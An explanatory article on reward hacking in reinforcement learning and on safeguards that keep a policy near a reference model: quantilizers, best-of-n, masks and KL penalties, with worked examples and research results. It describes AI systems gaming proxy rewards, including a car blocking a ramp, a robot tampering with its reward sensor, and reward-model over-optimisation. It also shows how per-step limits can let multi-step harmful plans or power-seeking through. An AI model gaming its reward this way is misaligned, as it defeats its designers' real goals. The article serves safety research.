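# Keeping a trained AI policy close to a reference model to limit reward hacking

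## The problem and the four kinds of limit

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the smooth flow of traffic. A system that optimises the score hard enough may learn behaviour that scores well but is bad by the standard its designers cared about. One family of safeguards keeps the system close to an earlier model that people have more reason to trust. Training can then make good behaviour more frequent, but it cannot move the system far from what the earlier model would plausibly have done.

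A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action or output. A chatbot's policy is its language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The user receives one reply drawn at random according to those probabilities. The *reference model*, which some papers call the base policy, is the earlier model or policy that designers compare the trained one to. It approximates, perhaps poorly, a *trusted policy*, which is the behaviour designers would like to stay close to, such as that of careful humans. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises. The *true reward* is how good the output is by the designers' real standard, which the training process cannot access.

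*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

### The car that would not merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) includes an example from traffic control. In a simulated motorway, cars from an on-ramp have to merge into the main stream. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the policy controls the acceleration of the few autonomous cars. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which seems nearly equivalent.

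Small neural networks trained on this proxy learned to merge, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the vehicles on the main road greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for anyone. But it lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp never arrived. The behaviour switched abruptly at a certain network size, and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues tried nine imperfect proxies across four simulated tasks. Five led to a fall in true reward, and four of those falls were sudden switches like this one, so good results from a smaller model would have given little warning.

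In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same simulator to measure the harm done by reward hacking. Their true reward was negative total commute time, reported here in thousands. A reference policy that drove like a human scored −2.28, while a policy trained on average speed with no safeguard scored −57.38, about 25 times worse. Training directly on commute time, which a real designer could not do, scored −0.93, so it was possible to improve on human-like driving. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves a system with a lower true reward than the reference policy, because the designers would then have done better to leave the reference policy alone.

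Designers might choose average speed as a proxy because it works among ordinary drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues found that under human-like driving, higher speed went with shorter commutes, and they base their formal definition of a proxy on this kind of correlation. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the designers never had to consider how well average speed would measure performance if one did.

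Pan and colleagues had also computed a correlation for the merging task and found it negative. They sampled policies during training, one from the first 1% and one at the peak of proxy reward, whereas the later study sampled human-like driving. The earlier study also measured the correlation across whole simulator runs, and the later one across single moments. The results are compatible because how well a proxy tracks the true reward depends on whose behaviour is sampled.

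### The idea under test

A proxy is usually reliable on the behaviour its designers had in mind, so it should stay reliable if the policy stays close to that behaviour.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal treatment of whether a proxy reward can be safe to optimise without limit. It calls a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. When policies may mix actions with any probabilities, this holds only in trivial cases, where one of the rewards is constant or the proxy is in effect the true reward on another scale. Designers who cannot write down the true reward therefore need some protection besides a better proxy.

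Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, give some direct evidence that proxies get worse away from familiar behaviour. They collected the replies that a language model produced while it trained against a learned reward model. They sorted these by whether every token (a word or piece of a word) could have occurred in the reward model's training data, as judged by a model of that data. They then paired each reply with one from the initial model and used the reward model to pick the better of the two, treating a stronger reward model's choice as correct. The proxy picked correctly 75.91% of the time for replies made only of familiar tokens and 58.10% of the time for the rest, where guessing would give 50%.

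The gap is large, but distance may not be its only cause. Unfamiliar replies became more common as training went on, and by then training had been selecting for replies that the reward model overrated. A positive correlation between proxy and true reward on familiar behaviour also does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation across the policies they sampled in most of their tasks, and reward hacking still occurred.

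Some researchers accept the intuition but doubt that the safeguard is worth having. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers methods that optimise "less strongly", on the theory that reward hacking takes more optimisation to discover than the desired behaviour does. It concludes that such methods would restrict planning and execution in general, which would reduce performance significantly, and that they are unlikely to be worth that loss. This is a forecast about a broad class of methods, and researchers can measure how much any particular limit reduces performance.

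### Support, and why it needs a threshold

Under the simplest definition, a policy stays near the reference model if it never does anything the reference model would not do. Formally, the trained policy must stay within the reference model's *support*, the set of outputs to which the reference model gives non-zero probability.

Taken literally, this requirement rules out almost nothing for language models. A language model usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities and never returns exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every token therefore gets some probability, and so does every finite reply that the rules of generation permit. This means the support includes both gibberish and the cleverest attempts to cheat the reward.

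Training pushes models to spread probability this way. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains that the penalty for a word that occurs is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero. Models therefore learn to put a little probability on every word. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform distribution. Cutting off the improbable words is then an attempt to recover the true support, meaning the set of words that could actually occur. The paper used truncation to improve the quality of generated text, but it also serves as a safety measure.

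In practice, an output counts as "outside the support" when its probability is below a chosen threshold. Wu and colleagues use such a threshold to define which solutions a model can access, because many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples will include them. An output with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ independent draws with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of seeing the output in a thousand draws is about one in a thousand.

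Choosing the threshold takes judgement, and a single number may not suit every context. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a threshold of around 0.0003 would still allow the sensible alternatives. After "The", thousands of words are reasonable and each has a low probability, so a fixed threshold removes many good ones. Hewitt and colleagues propose lowering the threshold when the model spreads its probability over many words.

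### One ratio, four limits

A threshold looks only at the reference model. One can also ask how much more probable training has made an output. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of output $y$ under the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for its probability under the reference model. The *probability ratio* is

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the trained policy produces the output as often as the reference model does, and a ratio of 100 means it produces the output a hundred times as often. All four kinds of safeguard limit this ratio, $w$.

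- A *mask* sets $w$ to zero outside an allowed set, usually the outputs or tokens whose reference probability exceeds a threshold. Inside the set it imposes no further penalty.
- A *quantilizer* caps the maximum of $w$. It samples at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference model's outputs, ranked by proxy reward, so no output becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before.
- A *KL penalty* restrains the average of $\log w$ under the trained policy. This average is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.
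- A *chi-squared penalty* restrains the average of $w$ itself, again under the trained policy. The chi-squared divergence is that average minus one, though some papers also halve it.

Capping the maximum gives the simplest guarantee. If no output is more than ten times as likely as under the reference model, no kind of harm that the reference model causes can become more than ten times as frequent. Jessica Taylor, who devised the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved the bound for expected cost, which is at most 10 times the reference model's for $q = 0.1$ and at most 100 times for $q = 0.01$, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015).

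The two averages and the maximum belong to one mathematical family, the Rényi divergences, which differ in how heavily they weigh large ratios. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that the value never falls as that weight increases. In the present terms,

$$\text{KL} \;\le\; \ln(1+\chi^2) \;\le\; \ln(\max w).$$

A cap on the maximum therefore also caps the average ratio and the KL divergence. The converse is false, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and still make some rare output enormously more likely. A mask that removes every complete output with reference probability below $\varepsilon$ also caps $w$ at $1/\varepsilon$, since no probability is greater than one. For long texts, any complete reply is extremely improbable, so masks have to work token by token and this implied cap becomes very weak.

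The average ratio has a special role, because it connects distance to the reliability of the proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study language models that choose replies with an imperfect reward model, and their analysis rests on an inequality of this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,|\text{error}|\,\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\text{error}^2\big]\;}$$

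Here the error is the gap between proxy and true reward. The first factor is the average ratio. The second is the proxy's mean squared error on the reference model's own outputs, which designers can reduce by fitting the proxy to human judgements of those outputs. If both factors are small, the proxy cannot be far wrong on average under the trained policy. This is the exact form of the idea under test, but it gives only an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller.

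The traffic controller makes a long series of small choices rather than producing a single output, and each choice changes the situation in which it makes the next. The natural way to compare two such policies is by their *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state, over time. Frequency matters because it is normal for a car to pause on a ramp but unusual for it to spend the whole run there. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one reply, comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing the replies.

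### Four answers

A small invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model can give only four answers to some question.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Ratio if the policy always gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Hack | 0.000999 | 5 | −10 | 1,001 |
| Novel and good | 0.000001 | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

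The proxy matches the true reward on three of the answers but is badly wrong about the hack. The reference model produces the hack about once in a thousand samples, and its mean true reward is 1.088. A policy optimised against the proxy without limit always produces the hack, because the hack has the highest proxy score, 5, but its true reward is −10.

Suppose a policy gives the hack one time in ten and otherwise answers as the reference model does. Its mean true reward is about −0.01, so it has lost all of the reference model's true reward. Its maximum ratio is 100 and its average ratio is 10.8, but its KL divergence is only 0.37 nats, which corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.4. A designer has to decide which measure to monitor, because the same policy looks extreme by its maximum ratio and mild by its KL divergence.

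For a policy that always gives the hack, the inequality bounds the proxy's error at 15, which is exactly the error. For a policy that always gives the novel answer, which is rarer than the hack by a factor of 999, the bound is 474 but the actual error is zero. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish a hack from a discovery. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about surprising solutions in general. They place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the AlphaGo move that astonished human Go experts, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

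## Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

A quantilizer samples from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the reference model's probability mass, and the outputs in that fraction keep their relative probabilities. At $q = 1$, the quantilizer imitates the reference model. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that always picks the highest-scoring output in the reference model's support.

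The ceiling of $1/q$ on the probability ratio takes only a few lines to prove. An output above the cut-off gets probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q$, and an output below it gets zero. The output at the cut-off may fit only partly into the top fraction. It gets the probability that remains, which cannot exceed $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q$ either. So $w(y) \le 1/q$ for every output. Now let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative. Then

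$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;=\; \sum_y w(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

The bound holds for all such costs at once, including costs that nobody has thought of.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy whose expected cost is guaranteed to be at most $1/q$ times the reference model's, whatever the non-negative cost function turns out to be. Designers might impose this requirement if they know only that the cost is never negative and that the reference model incurs little of it on average. Because all of the cost might fall on a single unknown output, the requirement forces $w(y) \le 1/q$ for each output. A policy then earns the most proxy reward by giving the highest-ranked outputs as much probability as this limit allows, working down the ranking until the probability runs out, which is what a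 quantilizer does.

The theorem applies even if designers can't describe what a hack looks like, but it requires a reference model that rarely does harm. It doesn't establish whether designers can get such a model.

### The four answers again

In the four-answer example, the hack, the novel answer and the good answer together have exactly 10% of the reference probability, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ samples from those three and drops the ordinary answer.

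| $q$ | How often it gives the hack | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference model) | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 2.03 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 5.00 | −9.99 |

As $q$ decreases, true reward peaks at $q = 0.1$, clearly above the reference model's. It falls below the reference model's once $q$ drops below about 0.013, and becomes far worse as $q$ shrinks further. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, so a designer who watches only the proxy can't tell that true reward has peaked.

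Define the cost of an answer as the amount by which the proxy overrates it, which is 15 for the hack and zero for the rest. The average cost is 0.015 for the reference model and 0.15, 1.5 and 15 for the three quantilizers. Each quantilizer's cost equals the theoretical limit, because any output that lies wholly above the cut-off becomes exactly $1/q$ times as likely. Outputs that the proxy badly overrates tend to rank near the top, so designers should expect costs close to the limit.

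### If the proxy also leaves out something good

Taylor's theorem assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only lower the true reward. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption. Carey writes the true reward as the proxy plus an unmodelled part $I$, which may be positive or negative. The designers know only that $I$ averages at least $-k$ over the reference behaviour. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the written goal but will still show it in the demonstrations.

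If $I$ never exceeds some number $c$, the quantilizer still has a guarantee:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{true}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{proxy}] \;-\; \frac{k}{q} \;-\; \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives Taylor's case. The last term accounts for the possibility that the reference model does unmodelled harm on some occasions and unmodelled good on others, so that its average looks fine, but a quantilizer could keep the harm and lose the good. This term grows fast. In the four-answer example with $q = 0.1$, the guarantee is 1.88 when $c = 0$. If the designers know only that $c$ is at most 1, the guarantee falls by 9, to −7.12, and plain imitation, which guarantees 1.09, becomes the safer choice.

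Carey's other two cases are worse for the quantilizer. If the unmodelled part is bounded below but not above, a pure maximiser and an imitator can each lose only a limited amount. The better of those two has the best guarantee, and no intermediate $q$ improves on it. If the unmodelled part is unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the reference model does and another action less often. If the first action carries an enormous harm and the second an offsetting benefit, the reference model comes out even, but the other policy's expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

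Much therefore depends on whether ordinary actions have large effects that the proxy misses. MIRI concedes that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in the reference distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor's assumption looks hard to defend for decisions about a country's economy, which can do a lot of good that the proxy misses, whereas an answer to a school arithmetic problem can do little.

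### Three experiments with human demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks that people had played. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the recorded human runs. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the runs and a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the proxy.

| Task | Human runs | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximiser did |
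|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill short of the finish |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

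The results cover $q$ = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 with five random seeds each, although the description of the methods gives a range of only 0.125 to 0.5. Quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks, but clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper at $q = 0.01$. At larger values of $q$ in Hopper they did not differ substantially from the imitator, and in the other two tasks they did somewhat worse. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is true of the maximiser but mostly false of imitation.

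The results also don't fit the theory. The quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because that is the only one of the three tasks where the unmodelled part of the reward has a ceiling, yet the clear success came in Hopper. Carey points out that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, since they learn from a sample of runs and copy them imperfectly. The amount of data may matter too. One per cent of the Hopper runs is about 38, but one per cent of the Video Pinball runs is about four, which is very little to learn a game from. The experiments are good evidence that imitating people's better attempts is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but weak evidence that filtering by the proxy adds much to imitation.

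### Quantilizing without a trusted policy

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to an agent that has no demonstrations. The agent moves among states, and the reward it observes is wrong in a few of them. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. A maximiser goes to the shower, whereas a quantilizing agent picks a random state from all those whose observed reward is above some threshold $\delta$ and stays there. If the shower is one of hundreds of high-scoring states, the robot will probably end up somewhere else.

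The proof makes the strong assumptions that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, meaning that for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$. Let $f$ be the fraction of corrupt states. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states pass the threshold $\delta$, so the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most $f/(1-\delta)$, and any uncorrupted one gives a true reward of at least $\delta$. The best threshold is $1-\sqrt{f}$, which guarantees an average true reward of $(1-\sqrt{f})^2$. With 0.1% of the states corrupt, the agent falls short of the best possible reward of 1 by at most about 0.06, whereas maximising agents can fall short by nearly 1 under the same conditions.

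Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. With four good tiles, Q-learning, a standard maximising method, stayed on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold, so the method needed good options to outnumber corrupt ones. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it.

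This version relies on good states outnumbering bad ones, while Taylor's relies on a reference model that rarely does harm. This argument can fail when the agent chooses among policies instead of states. If one corrupt state is easy to reach, thousands of different policies may score highly by passing through it, so sampling among them doesn't avoid it. Everitt and colleagues repair the proof by choosing policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, but they describe the resulting procedure as unsuitable for practical use.

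### Best-of-n has nearly the same guarantee

Quantilizers are more practical for language models than LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* suggests. The page calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, describe building one by estimating the cut-off score from a batch of samples, then drawing from the reference model until a sample exceeds it, which takes about $1/q$ draws on average. They add that best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, is even simpler and almost as good.

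Best-of-n can return an output $y$ only if $y$ is among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Best-of-n is therefore at most $n$ times as likely as the reference model to return any given output, and the expected value of any non-negative cost function is at most $n$ times its value under the reference model. The same bounds hold for any rule that selects one of $n$ reference samples, because the argument doesn't depend on how the sample is chosen.

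The KL divergence takes a short calculation. Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's probability that scores below it. If there are no ties, a single draw is equally likely to land at any rank, and the highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. That density is also the probability ratio at rank $u$, so

$$\text{KL} \;=\; \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

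When several outputs tie, or when single outputs hold a noticeable share of the probability, the divergence can be smaller than the formula's value but not larger. The formula gives 1.40 nats for $n = 10$ and 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$. It lets researchers plot best-of-n on the same axis as training with a KL penalty, as in plots of the best-known scaling laws for reward over-optimisation.

The same density gives an average ratio of $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. A quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ has the same maximum ratio, but its average ratio is $n$ and its KL divergence is $\ln n$. Best-of-n therefore stays closer to the reference model on average, but gets a lower proxy reward. With $n = 10$, its output has an average rank of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer.

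These formulas also suggest why a large $n$ is a poor choice. Increasing $n$ from 10 to 1,000 raises the average rank only from 0.91 to 0.999 but multiplies the average ratio by about 95. The limit on the proxy's average error depends on the square root of that ratio, so it becomes almost ten times looser. In the four-answer example, the mean true reward under best-of-n is 1.53 at $n = 10$, peaks at about 1.64 near $n = 20$, and falls to 0.86 at $n = 100$ and −5.58 at $n = 1{,}000$.

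### Over-optimisation in language models and robots

Huang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real models. They ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a general-purpose reward model to choose among the answers. As $n$ grew, accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They also proved that best-of-n can get worse past some value of $n$, because more draws turn up more of the rare answers that the reward model overrates.

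Huang and colleagues also proved that any selection method will, in some cases, fall short of a better policy by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is the better policy's average probability ratio to the reference model and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs. Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ can match this limit if the better policy's ratio has a low maximum, but not if only its average is low. To match it in that case too, they replace the final choice with a sampling rule based on the chi-squared divergence, whose performance does not decay as $n$ grows.

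Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much this matters in practice. They note that in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the more complicated rule, either in performance or in the number of samples needed. They also change the measure of success to the *win rate*, which is how often a judge with the true reward would prefer the chosen answer to a fresh answer from the reference model. Similarly, they measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong answer from a pair. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of scores, so a measure that ignores their scale suits it. By this standard, best-of-n with a tuned $n$ is optimal.

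The win rate has a serious flaw as a measure of safety, though, because it counts a catastrophic answer as only one lost comparison. In the four-answer example, as $n$ goes from 10 to 100, the win rate of best-of-n against the reference model rises from 77% to 86%, while its mean true reward falls from 1.53 to 0.86, below the reference model's 1.09. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good expected true reward.

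They agree that best-of-n still over-optimises when $n$ is too large, even when measured by win rate, and they propose a variant that provably does not. The variant penalises only the probability that a policy gives to outputs beyond $M$ times their reference probability, for some chosen $M$. The penalty is zero exactly when no output exceeds that limit, so it acts as a soft version of the quantilizer's ceiling with $q = 1/M$.

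All of these methods are hard to tune when nobody can measure the true reward. On GSM8K, researchers can find the best $n$ because every problem has a known answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy too far must reduce true performance, and presents HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the point at which to stop. It also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which randomises the number of draws and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. In its experiments, hedged methods significantly outperformed plain best-of-n with little extra computation.

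Another approach tries to detect answers that the reward model overrates. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. On GSM8K, the accuracy of plain best-of-n again rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while accuracy under this method kept improving. The paper criticises the rule of Huang and colleagues as too conservative because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual. The new method still penalises unusual answers, so it would presumably also lower the score of an excellent answer of a very unfamiliar kind.

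Over-optimisation also appears outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, with a separate verifier to score candidate actions. It tests a softened best-of-n, which picks among 75 candidates at random but favours those with higher scores. The robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely without any selection, and the better settings of the softened rule added eight or nine percentage points. Settings that favoured high scores only slightly lost most of this gain because they ignored useful information in the scores, while settings that favoured them very strongly followed the verifier's mistakes. No single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of verifier error, and the paper calls softened selection a modest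 remedy.

### Ten decisions in a row

The ceiling of $1/q$ applies to a single choice. An agent that makes ten separate choices, each with $q = 0.1$, can make a particular sequence of ten actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model, because the ratios multiply. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, the reference model takes each step with probability 0.1, and the proxy ranks each step first. An agent that quantilizes each step separately will complete the plan every time, while the reference model completes it on average once in ten billion attempts.

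Taylor recognised this weakness from the start and gave the example of a trading program that buys or sells one share each minute. The reference policy chooses between the two by tossing a coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million entries it runs the resulting file as software. No single trade is unusual, but the right sequence of trades could encode a dangerous program, which the computer would then run.

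One remedy is to quantilize whole plans, which restores the ceiling of $1/q$ for the entire sequence but gives up most of the improvement in score. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of ten independent scores, each drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Quantilizing each step at $q = 0.1$ gives an average score of 0.95 per step, but sampling from the best 10% of whole plans gives only about 0.66 per step. Reaching 0.95 with whole plans would require a far smaller $q$, which would make the guarantee far weaker and require far more samples.

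The other remedy is to assume that harms add up. If each decision does separate damage and doesn't change the situation the agent faces in the next one, then each decision's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the reference model's, and so is the total. This assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot that answers unrelated questions from different people. It fails for the trading program, where all the damage comes from the combination of decisions, and it is doubtful for any agent that works towards a goal over many steps. A version of the quantilizer for such agents caps how often the trained policy visits each state relative to the reference policy. A computer can find the best policy of this kind efficiently, but only when the environment is finite and fully known.

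### When only hacks score highly

A quantilizer may also fail within a single decision if nearly everything in the top fraction $q$ is a hack, as in the top 0.1% of the four-answer example. The cost bound still holds there, but it offers no real protection because it allows a thousandfold increase in a harm that was already noticeable. Raising $q$ helps as long as there are honest outputs a little further down the ranking. If high proxy scores always come with high costs, no value of $q$ gives a good result, and the designers need a better proxy.

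Discarding the very top of the ranking as well would not improve a quantilizer's worst case if its designers know nothing about which outputs are costly. The harm could equally well lie in the band they keep, and the proxy reward would be lower. In the four-answer example, dropping the top 0.1% and sampling from the rest of the top 10% would give the good answer every time, but only because the reader knows where the hack is. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* doubts that a lower band would help much in practice, since it would usually contain bad actions too. Designers with evidence that the proxy's errors grow quickly near the top have a reason to cut it off, but that is more information than Taylor's theorem assumes.

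### Quantilizers and power-seeking

MIRI presented quantilizers partly as a way to avoid AI systems that seize resources. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose a plan to seize resources if such plans are rare in the reference distribution. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a result that seems to conflict with this argument, which is that quantilizers and best-of-n share maximisers' tendency to seek power. They count keeping more options open as seeking power. In their main illustration, the video-game character Pac-Man can turn towards a ghost and die, or turn away and later reach either a cherry or an apple. However values are assigned to these three outcomes, if those values are swapped around in every possible way, a maximiser stays alive in at least twice as many of the resulting versions as it dies in, because staying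 alive leaves two outcomes open and dying leaves one.

Their proof for both methods assumes that the reference distribution is uniform over the available outcomes, which removes the safeguard that a trusted reference model provides. A uniform distribution puts more probability on the larger set of outcomes, and even an agent that picks outcomes at random, with no goal, shows the same tendency in their framework. A trusted reference model is useful because it is far from uniform. If it seizes power once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in ten thousand, whatever its goal. The result is therefore a good argument against quantilizing over every physically possible action, but a much weaker one against quantilizing over what careful people would do. For an agent with human-like habits, the worry about repeated decisions is stronger, since the agent could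 gain power through many steps that are each ordinary.

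## The KL penalty

Unlike a quantilizer, which sets a hard limit on the probability ratio, a KL penalty allows the trained policy to make an output much more likely than the reference model does. It instead lowers the policy's score for every nat of divergence from the reference model. The penalty is the standard safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies and then train a language model to score well on it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular control on over-optimisation in RLHF as of 2026.

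### The objective and its optimum

Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the proxy reward of output $y$. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of proxy reward that one nat of divergence costs.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. The first is to write out the KL divergence and take out a factor of $-\beta$, which gives

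$$J(\pi) \;=\; -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z \;=\; \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

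$$J(\pi) \;=\; \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For a chatbot, the formula applies separately to each prompt.

The optimal policy's odds between any two outputs are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first output's proxy reward minus the second's. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes nothing. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

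### The four answers under a penalty

In the four-answer example, the optimal policies are as follows.

| $\beta$ | How often it gives the hack | KL divergence (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0 | 1.10 | 1.088 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.004 | 1.13 | 1.094 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.18 | 1.077 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 3.96 | 3.74 | −5.95 |

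The best true reward achievable with the KL penalty is about 1.094, hardly better than the reference model's. On the same four answers, a quantilizer reached 1.88 and best-of-n about 1.64. Those methods use only the ranking of the scores, whereas the KL optimum also uses their size. The good answer scores one point above the ordinary answer, and the hack scores four points above it. A penalty weak enough to double the odds of the good answer against the ordinary one therefore multiplies the odds of the hack against the ordinary one by 16.

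The penalty does much better if the hack is rarer. Suppose the reference model gives the hack one time in a billion, and the probability removed from the hack goes to the ordinary answer. Then the true reward is about 1.23 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.45 at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.2$ it reaches 1.99, the same as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would now get, because the policy gives the novel answer 17% of the time, which makes up for giving the hack 2.5% of the time. At $\beta = 0.15$ the policy gives the hack 40% of the time and the true reward is −1.8.

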